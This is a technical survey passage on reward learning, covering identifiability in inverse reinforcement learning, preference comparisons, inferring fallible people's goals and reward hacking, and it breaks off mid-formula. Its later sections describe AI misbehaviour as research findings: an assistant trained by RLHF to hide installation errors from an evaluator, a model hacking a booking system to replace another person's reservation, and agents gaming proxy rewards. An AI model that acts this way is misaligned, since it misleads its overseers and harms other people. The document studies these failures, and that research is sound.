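Risk aversion is easier to express. A cautious person might prefer a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Valuing points by their square root gives this preference, since √5 is 2.24 and half of √11 is 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce a curved scale like this across all trajectories. If two Markov rewards put every trajectory in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A Markov reward fails here because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how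 many points the agent already has. Adding the running total to the state (and the time, if there is discounting) solves this, because the reward can then be the increase in the square root. Even then, a reward can't express a penalty on the variance between runs. A policy that always earns 0 and one that always earns 10 both have zero variance, while tossing a coin between them has a variance of 25. If variance were an average over runs, the coin toss would also have zero variance.

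Skalse and Abate call the third class modal tasks, because they concern what is possible and not just what happens. One example is that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. In any one environment, a reward can express this by penalizing states from which the agent can't return. But no single reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task depends on the environment only trivially. Letting the reward depend on the agent's history doesn't help, because a robot that goes through a door and keeps walking has the same history whether or not the door locked behind it.

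The limit applies to expressing a task as a single reward and maximizing its expected sum, and doesn't make the tasks unlearnable. Algorithms exist for strict priorities, for constraints and for some modal tasks. If a task's objective is a smooth function of several expected returns, training can follow the gradient of that function directly.

Suppose we add to that formula a bonus for randomness, β times the entropy of the agent's policy, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. If helping either group earns the same reward, the unique optimal policy is then to toss a coin at each step. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that with this bonus, any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for infinitely many reward functions, so knowing the policy is not enough to identify the reward.

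### Why one expert does not reveal the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from the behaviour of someone good at a task. The reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind leave only one candidate.

To see why several candidates remain, choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Along any path, the extra terms add up to

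[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every term after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent has no influence over its starting state, so all policies lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Nothing in the argument depends on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999, and developers use it to give an agent hints that speed up learning without changing its goal.

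Now suppose an expert maximizes expected return plus the entropy bonus. Let V(s) be the highest value attainable from state s, bonuses included, and let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΣT(s′ | s, a)V(s′), where the sum runs over next states. The expert's policy is π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γΣT(s′ | s, a)V(s′)

An observer who watches for long enough can learn the policy π and the transition probabilities T, but not the value function V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function of the state can serve as V, and that each choice gives exactly one reward function compatible with the behaviour. Any two of these reward functions differ by a shaping term averaged over next states, γΣT(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 40 unknown values. The policy supplies only three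 independent numbers per state, because its probabilities add up to one, so it provides 30 numbers and leaves 10 unknowns. More demonstrations would not help, since the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy.

The econometricians Magnac and Thesmar proved the equivalent result in 2002 for people whose payoffs include random shocks. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that the two models predict identical behaviour and states the results as one theorem. The chatbot problem is a special case with a single step. There is no next state, so V reduces to an unknown constant for each prompt, the reward level that comparisons between answers cannot determine.

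Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. At the anchor action, V is then the only unknown in the equation for r, so the equation determines V, which in turn determines all the other rewards. Kang calls the assumption a normalization because it doesn't restrict the behaviour the model can explain. But if the assumed anchor reward is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, and they can give bad predictions once the environment changes. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one representative reward by least squares and proves how accurately a finite sample can estimate it, but here too an accurate estimate may be far from the true reward.

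### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what many kinds of data leave unknown about a reward function. They assume unlimited data, a known discount factor and a correct model of how people choose. They also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds an ambiguity. A demonstrator's policy depends only on the average reward of each action, so it does not reveal how that reward is divided among the possible next states.

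| Unlimited data | What stays unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| An optimal expert who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| An expert with an entropy bonus, or one who picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q assumes optimal behaviour afterwards | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among next states |
| Noisy comparisons of path fragments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
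| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of path fragments | At least the scale of the reward; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero. Also the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete paths | At least the ambiguity of the noisy version, plus the scale |
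| Noiseless choices between gambles over complete paths | Exactly the ambiguity of noisy comparisons of complete paths, plus the scale |

"Noisy" here means that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with return as the reward. Noisy answers are more informative than perfect ones because the frequency of errors shows how much better one path is than another. If a person picks the better path 73% of the time at η = 1, the difference is one point, whereas always picking it would reveal only the order. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on all the answers reflecting one reward. When people disagree, their comparisons may not even determine average welfare.

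Comparisons of fragments do so well in the table partly because fragments can have any length. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero, reveals the level of the reward as well as differences. Real datasets rarely contain such comparisons. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) instead assume that the two segments in each comparison have the same length and that the learner does not know the discount factor. They ask only whether every reward that fits the comparisons has the same optimal policies as the true reward. If people compare segments by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment, there are three cases in which a reward can fit the comparisons but have different optimal policies.

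- When answers are noiseless. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. People prefer winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth −0.5 on average with a prize of 9 and +0.5 with a prize of 11.
- When episodes can end at different times. Adding the same constant to every step does not affect comparisons of equally long segments. But if an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 points per step turns the loss into a gain, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal for as long as possible.
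- When each segment is a single step. The discount factor has no effect on such comparisons, but it can change the best policy. A reward of 2 that arrives three steps from now is worth 1.46 today at γ = 0.9 and 0.25 at γ = 0.5, so only a patient agent should prefer it to a reward of 1 today.

Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known work on training language models from comparisons uses segments of a single step. Using single-step segments is harmless if the step is a complete answer and nothing follows it, because the discount factor then does not affect training either. It would matter for an agent that learned from one-step comparisons and then acted over many steps.

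Their alternative is to model people as comparing segments by regret, the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps, where V and Q are the value functions of an optimal policy. They illustrate this with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second, which has lower regret.

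Under this model the comparisons always identify the optimal policies, because a segment has zero regret exactly when all of its actions are optimal. The model also predicted people's choices better than partial return in a delivery game on a grid, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. It assumes that people can recognize optimal behaviour, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well. The comparisons still don't identify the reward, because potential shaping lowers V(s) and Q(s, a) by the same Φ(s) and so leaves every regret unchanged.

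### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity about a reward is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues use this test to determine which kinds of data are sufficient for which purposes. Most of the kinds in the table are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. Noiseless comparisons of paths or fragments are not, because they show only which one is better, and choosing between risky actions requires knowing how much better.

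The situation is different in a new environment. Suppose a robot at a junction can take the left or right corridor. The left corridor leads to a laboratory 80% of the time and to a storeroom 20% of the time, and the right corridor has these odds reversed. The robot receives a reward of 10 for unloading in the laboratory or 5 for unloading in the storeroom, and then the task ends. At γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 8.1 and going right is worth 5.4. An expert with an entropy bonus of β = 1 goes left 94% of the time.

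We now apply shaping with a potential of 10 in the laboratory, 5 in the storeroom and 0 elsewhere. The reward depends only on state and action, so the shaping term is an average over possible next states, weighted by the building's current transition probabilities.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | 8.1 |
| Go right | 0 | 5.4 |
| Unload in the laboratory | 10 | 0 |
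| Unload in the storeroom | 5 | 0 |

The shaped reward favours going left, regardless of where the robot ends up. Both rewards predict the same behaviour, so no amount of watching the expert in this building can distinguish them.

Then someone rebuilds the corridors so that the left one leads to the laboratory only 20% of the time. Going right is now worth 8.1 and going left 5.4. A robot that plans with the shaped reward still goes left and loses 2.7 points, a third of the 8.1 it could have had. The CoinRun agent made a similar mistake when it kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved.

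The general proof that shaping is harmless does not cover this case, because the averaged term still reflects the old building. If the shaped reward depended on the next state, it would be 9 for reaching the laboratory and 4.5 for reaching the storeroom, and the robot would choose correctly in both buildings. But letting the reward depend on the next state also allows the other ambiguity from the table. Suppose the reward for going left is −10 if the robot reaches the laboratory and +40 if it reaches the storeroom. These average to zero in the old building, like the true reward for going left, but to 30 in the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if demonstrations are the only data, a reward that fits them perfectly can have any average value for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. When the reward depends only on state and action, shaping is the only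 ambiguity that remains.

### Ways to reduce the ambiguity

Watching the same expert in both buildings solves the problem with the corridors. Let d be the reward for going left minus the reward for going right, and let D be the reward in the laboratory minus the reward in the storeroom. The expert's choices show that d + 0.54D = 2.7 in the old building and d − 0.54D = −2.7 in the new one, where 0.54 is the discount factor times the difference in the chance of reaching the laboratory. The only solution is d = 0 and D = 5, which is correct. Watching the expert in the old building with a second discount factor also works. At γ = 0.5 the equation is d + 0.3D = 1.5, which gives the same solution when combined with the first equation.

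Cao and colleagues prove that behavior under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can identify the whole reward up to a constant. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, identification from two environments fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same alternative reward. For example, a bonus for unloading in either room doesn't change the robot's choice of corridor in either building, so it can't be inferred from the data. The bonus would matter if the robot could later choose to enter neither room.

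These results also depend on how the expert chooses. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the condition for identification from entropy to a wide class of similar bonuses. The extension does not cover an expert who always takes the best action, or who does so except for occasional random moves. Such an expert reveals which action is best but not by how much. In the two buildings, the observer would learn only that d + 0.54D is positive and d − 0.54D is negative. In a third building, where the left corridor leads to the laboratory 60% of the time and the right one 40%, going left is better if d + 0.18D is positive. Going left is therefore better under the true values, d = 0 and D = 5, but d = −0.4 and D = 1 fit the same observations and would make going right better. An expert with an unknown pattern of mistakes is even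 harder to interpret.

Restricting the form of the reward can remove the need for the second environment. If rewards depend only on the state, d must be zero, and one building is enough to find D. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, relies on this restriction to separate the reward from the potential. Kang argues that the guarantee of this separation also requires deterministic transitions, training data that cover a well-connected set of states, and an exact solution to the training problem. If rewards do not depend only on the state, for example because the left corridor has a toll, the method attributes the toll to the rooms.

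Another possibility is to collect richer answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people say that two paths are incomparable because each is better in some respect, so that a separate reward can be learned for each objective. But these rewards are harder to identify. In their model, the answers depend only on the sum of the differences between two paths and on how spread out those differences are. With two objectives, the data don't determine which objective is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit. For example, differences of (2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, 1) have the same sum and spread, although the first path is much better on the first objective in one case and much worse in the other. The sum of the objectives can still be identified, so it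 is safe to compute a policy that maximizes it. With two objectives, policies that are optimal for any weighting of the learned rewards are also optimal for some weighting of the true ones. With three, this holds only approximately once the weights are far enough from equal.

A developer who cannot remove the ambiguity can plan for it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. Suppose the candidates for the rebuilt corridors are the true reward, the shaped reward and the mixtures of the two. Always going left or always going right risks a loss of 2.7, while tossing a coin limits the loss to 1.35. No policy can guarantee a smaller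 loss, so 1.35 measures how much could be lost because of the missing information.

The answer depends heavily on which candidate rewards are allowed. The potential can be arbitrarily large, so the possible loss is infinite unless rewards are limited. Lazzati and Metelli therefore require rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Their efficient algorithm is also limited to estimating how much better one policy is than another. Preparing for the worst case can raise the expected loss. A developer might be 90% sure that the robot's job is about the rooms and give the shaped reward the remaining 10%. The developer's expected loss would then be 0.27 for always going right, compared with 1.35 for the coin toss. Watching the expert make enough choices in the rebuilt corridors would reduce the loss to zero.

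## Can the goals of a fallible person be inferred?

An observer who infers a reward from an expert's behaviour has to assume something about how the expert chooses, such as that the expert always takes the best action or makes random errors of a known kind. People also forget things, put things off and misjudge odds, and nobody has a complete theory of how they do so. The observer therefore has to use the same behaviour to work out both what a person wants and how well they pursue it.

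*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and take his confident manner as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. These two rewards are exact opposites, and each explains the call.

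### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a pair (p, R). The reward R gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1. The planner p is a function from rewards to policies, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, and call a pair compatible if p(R) = π.

Every reward belongs to some compatible pair, because p can be a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The table lists four pairs that are especially easy to construct. R_π is the reward that gives 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action.

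| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and acts out of habit |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | Wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | Dislikes everything they do and always chooses the worst action |
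| Reversed: changes the sign of the reward, then plans as the person really does | −R, where R is the true reward | Wants the opposite of what they really want and pursues it backwards |

These pairs all predict the same behaviour, so a system that only imitates people does not need to choose between them. The choice matters for a system meant to serve people's goals without copying their mistakes. Observing people in more environments does not settle it. Watching an expert in a second building could reveal the reward for the corridors because the observer knew the planner. Here the planner is unknown, and all four pairs still fit even if π covers every building.

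### What the ambiguity can cost

Suppose an AI system has to act for the person while every reward remains possible. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. They show that whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

To prove this, let D be the largest possible regret, and let R be a reward under which the best policy beats the worst by D. If the system's policy falls short of the best by x under R, it beats the worst by D − x. Under −R every difference changes sign, so the worst policy becomes the best, and the system's policy falls short of it by D − x. At least one of these two shortfalls, x and D − x, must be D/2 or more.

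A choice between two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1, meets the bound exactly. Choosing the wrong action loses 2 relative to the right one, and tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1. With ten actions, one worth 1 and the other nine worth −1, choosing at random loses 1.8 on average, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

This is a worst case over all rewards, including absurd ones. Few people would take seriously the idea that someone dislikes everything they do, so it seems natural to give such explanations less weight.

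### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is the usual way to choose among explanations that fit the same evidence. A common measure of an explanation's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Many impossibility results about learning no longer hold once simpler hypotheses get more weight, but the result about inferring a fallible person's goals still does.

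This is because a few extra lines can turn the shortest program that outputs the true pair into one that outputs a degenerate pair. The lines apply p to R, which gives π, and then output the indifferent planner for π with a reward of zero. So the degenerate pair needs at most c more bits than the true one, where c is the length of the extra lines. Similar additions produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, and changing two signs produces the reversed one. Counting computing time as well as length does not help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as π.

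The argument depends on the programming language. As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, one could invent a language in which the program "0" outputs the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and which languages count as reasonable is an open problem. The paper's claims are therefore not all equally well established.

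| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Every reward is compatible with every policy | Proved |
| The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair | Proved for languages in which the extra lines take at most c bits; semi-formal for "reasonable" languages in general |
| The reversed pair is within c bits of the true pair | The same |
| The true pair is well above the minimum complexity | Conjectured, with qualitative arguments |

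The conjecture matters because the proved claims alone allow a simplicity prior to favour the true pair. A standard simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so c bits correspond to a factor of 2^c. If c is 10, the true pair could still be 1,024 times as probable as a degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this on the grounds that a realistic planner has to contain a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. These are good reasons to expect the true pair to be complex, but they don't prove it.

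### Assumptions that restore inference

People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions because they determine what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions, since every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour. Examining the person's internal reasoning might help. If Alice estimates her chances from the cards, she wants the money, and if she estimates them from Bob's manner, she wants him to win. But someone would first have to establish which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

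An assumption that fixes the whole planner is enough to infer the reward, apart from ambiguities such as potential shaping. Much weaker assumptions are enough for some purposes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how far a person may depart from each standard model before inference goes wrong. For example, the usual model of noisy choice finds the right optimal policies only if people take optimal actions most often, as Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) summarize the result in *Supervised Reward Inference*. The model can therefore tolerate a lot of random error, but not mistakes that people make most of the time.

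Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a strong assumption. Researchers can avoid it when they already know the reward. For example, if a player serving in a game earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing, researchers can infer the player's beliefs from the player's choices.

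Schwarzer and colleagues propose a general method that trains a network on behaviour from tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to predict the reward from the behaviour without an explicit model of planning. They prove that with enough data the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows, provided that people behave the same way in training and in use. In simulated robot tasks, the method worked even with arbitrarily bad demonstrations. Its normative assumption is that people behave the same way in both settings. However, people may make different mistakes when playing for an assigned score than when choosing a career, and checking this would require knowing what they want from the career.

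### How accurate does the model of a person have to be?

Any practical model of a person will be slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming result and one reassuring result about how such errors affect the inferred reward. The reward has an unknown parameter θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the data most likely under the assumed model.

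The alarming result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any dataset, a person could exist whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence, in every state and for every θ, but whose inferred θ is wrong by a constant fraction of its range. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if θ is near 0 and high ones if θ is near 1. The observer sees one choice, close to 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around the observed choice. If the interval has a width of 10⁻¹², they still pick from it less than once in 1,000 choices, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01. Yet the observed choice is hundreds of millions of times as likely if θ is near 0 than if it is near 1.

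This is a worst case, because the data happened to fall exactly in the interval where the quirk occurs. Nearly all further choices by the same person would fall outside that interval and correct the estimate.

The reassuring result assumes that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. With unlimited data, the model's average loss at the true θ exceeds its lowest average loss by at most d, the KL divergence between the person and the model. Because of the curvature, the θ with the lowest loss is then within √(2d/c) of the true θ. A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter bound on the error, and at c = 1, reducing d from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the bound from 0.14 to 0.014. The assumption fails if an action becomes less likely and then more likely again as θ rises, and Hong and colleagues found a nine-square grid where this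 happens.

Other experiments used simulated people who were short-sighted, who misjudged how their actions worked or who were still learning, as well as a policy that imitated ten human players of the game Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. In every case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the person became more accurate, with no sudden jumps. But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, and a full reward function can be wrong in many more ways.

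Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude, contrary to Hong and colleagues, that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and use a distance that can be small between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. For example, multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two such rewards. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

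Near-ties show why the measure matters. If someone picks A over B 50.1% of the time, and an unmodelled habit lowers this to 49.9%, the inferred difference in reward moves by only 0.008 at η = 1, but it changes sign. The sign change does little harm if A and B are nearly equal in value, but it can do a lot if the decision is important and the person chooses almost at random.

In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong type of irrationality hurt inference much more than the irrationality itself did. It compared inference that used the correct type with inference that always assumed noisy rationality. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so they went to a nearby reward, unaware of a distant one. Under the noisy-rationality model, this choice was evidence that the distant reward was not much better.

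### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

An unbiased person can still give misleading feedback. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models an evaluator who sees only an observation of each run, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares runs by their expected return under that belief, with Bradley–Terry noise. Ordinary RLHF then learns how good each run looks to the evaluator, and under ideal conditions it finds the policy that looks best.

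In one of their examples, with numbers added, an assistant tries to install software. The installation succeeds half of the time, and a success is worth 10. A failure is worth −4 if the log shows the error message and −6 if the assistant suppresses it. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant skipped it, which is worth 0, or hid a failure. The evaluator therefore values such a log at −3.

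| Behaviour | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 3 | 3 |
| Install and hide errors | 2 | 3.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −3 |

RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better while making the evaluator overestimate it more. This would not happen if the evaluator believed that silence meant a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time.

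Too much suspicion causes a different failure, called overjustification. Suppose that a successful installation is worth 6 if it is quiet and 5 if it produces a long, unwanted log. If the evaluator suspects half of the time that a silent assistant did nothing, the quiet installation looks worth only 3. The assistant then learns to produce the long log because it looks better to the evaluator, even though the quiet installation is worth more.

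Lang and colleagues prove that if the state fully determines what the evaluator sees, at least one of these failures occurs whenever RLHF replaces a truly optimal policy with one that looks better but is worse. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the evaluator's average overestimation minus their average underestimation. The replacement raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. The result also holds for DPO.

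Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives an everyday example. A user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the model hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees only the new reservation and gives a thumbs up. Dragan recommends that systems remain uncertain about the reward, but points out that uncertainty does not correct systematically biased feedback.

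Modelling the evaluator's beliefs partly solves this problem. If a developer knows these beliefs exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every run, up to a constant and any change that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs. In the installation example, a success produces the same message whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so the comparisons can't determine the value of each kind of success separately. Some reward functions that fit the comparisons therefore still favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary RLHF failed. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the optimal policy in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck.

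When no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the belief model provably cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But according to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), developers cannot model real beliefs precisely because they don't have a list of the features people pay attention to. Letting evaluators see more avoids the need for such a model, though checking complex work in full takes time.

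### When means look like ends

People often judge a situation by what it is likely to lead to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or may just want to be healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that mistaking a means for an end can produce the worst possible behaviour, even if people understand their situation perfectly.

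In their example, an agent moves between three states. It starts in a common state with a reward of 0, where each attempt to move on succeeds with probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. The final state has a reward of M and leads straight back to the common state.

Let ε = 0.1 and M = 10. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of ten steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two. It earns 10 − 1 = 9 over these 12 steps, or 0.75 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst policy stays in the intermediate state and earns −1 per step.

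Now suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state, and judge each step by its reward plus the value V of the state it leads to. V is the expected future reward, relative to the average of 0.75 per step, if the agent behaves optimally. Both steps earn the same immediate reward, so only V affects the choice. Standard reward learning assumes that the choices reflect reward alone, so with unlimited comparisons it learns V plus a constant.

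| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 7.5 |
| Final | 10 | 9.25 |

The intermediate state gets a learned reward of 7.5 because reaching it saves an average wait of ten steps, each worth 0.75. Staying there earns 7.5 per step, compared with (7.5 + 9.25)/12, or about 1.4, for the full cycle. So the optimal policy for the learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step. At ε = 0.1, this happens for every M above about 1.12.

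Comparing longer stretches of behaviour produces a mixture of reward and value instead. In this example, the agent still gets stuck if value makes up more than about 22% of the mixture. With ε = 0.001 and M = 1,000, that threshold is about 0.2%. Potential shaping also rewards progress but avoids this problem because its bonuses cancel out.

The comparisons contain enough information to avoid the failure. A developer who knows that they reveal V, and who knows the transition probabilities, can recover the true reward by subtracting the expected V of the next state from the V of the current one and adding the average reward. For the intermediate state, this gives 7.5 − 9.25 + 0.75 = −1, and for the other two states it gives 0 and 10. This method depends on people judging V correctly, which is harder in an unfamiliar environment.

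Marklund and colleagues expect this problem when an agent can rarely revisit the states people really want but can easily revisit the states that lead to them. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

### People who are still learning what they want

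People often discover what they like by trying things, so their early choices can be poor evidence of their goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees such a person's choices but not the rewards the person experiences.

They first assume only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find good options by treating the person's latest choice as the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 more in total than the person does. If the person's total loss after T choices is at most √T, then over 10,000 choices the person loses at most 100 and the observer at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

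No method can recover the rest of the reward under this assumption. Someone who always watches the same film may like all films equally or dislike all the others, and has no regret in either case. An observer would therefore not know which film to recommend if that one became unavailable.

An observer can infer more if the person chooses noisily, with probabilities proportional to exp(η × estimated reward), and the person's estimates approach the truth quickly enough. Early mistakes then become a shrinking share of the data, and an observer who knows η can calculate the differences in reward from how often the person picks each option. For tasks with many steps, the same method recovers the long-run value of each action relative to the others in that state, not the reward itself. The error bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the least popular action, so it is weak for actions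 the person rarely chooses.

Both assumptions imply that people come to recognize what is good for them. Dragan describes people with an addiction who want to be free of it but, in the moment, approve of responses that reinforce it. If their choices never change, an observer who relies on either assumption will conclude that they want the addiction.

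## Which imperfect objectives are safe to optimize without limit?

A reward inferred from fallible people will usually be wrong somewhere. That would matter less if developers could find harmless proxies, which training could maximize without lowering the true value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether such proxies exist depends mostly on which policies the system can follow.

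"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and switching to a policy that scores higher on one reward never lowers the other. Some unhackable pairs are uninteresting, either because the rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically, or because one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value and so never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the other reward.

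Suppose a robot can clean or skip each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable here, because a higher proxy score means cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Whether a proxy can safely count all three rooms equally depends on their true values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, an equal count is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, an equal count wrongly favours cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

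Even an unhackable proxy can have a poor optimum. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans both but never cleans the kitchen gets the maximum proxy reward but only two-thirds of the true value.

### Why random choices remove the safe proxies

The attic-and-bedroom proxy, which was safe before, becomes hackable if the robot can clean each room with some probability. Cleaning only the kitchen, every time, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward.

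Skalse and colleagues prove that when a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on that set of policies must also be equivalent on it. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

The reason is geometric. Let F(s, a) be a policy's visit count, the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The policy's expected return is

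J = Σ r(s, a)·F(s, a)

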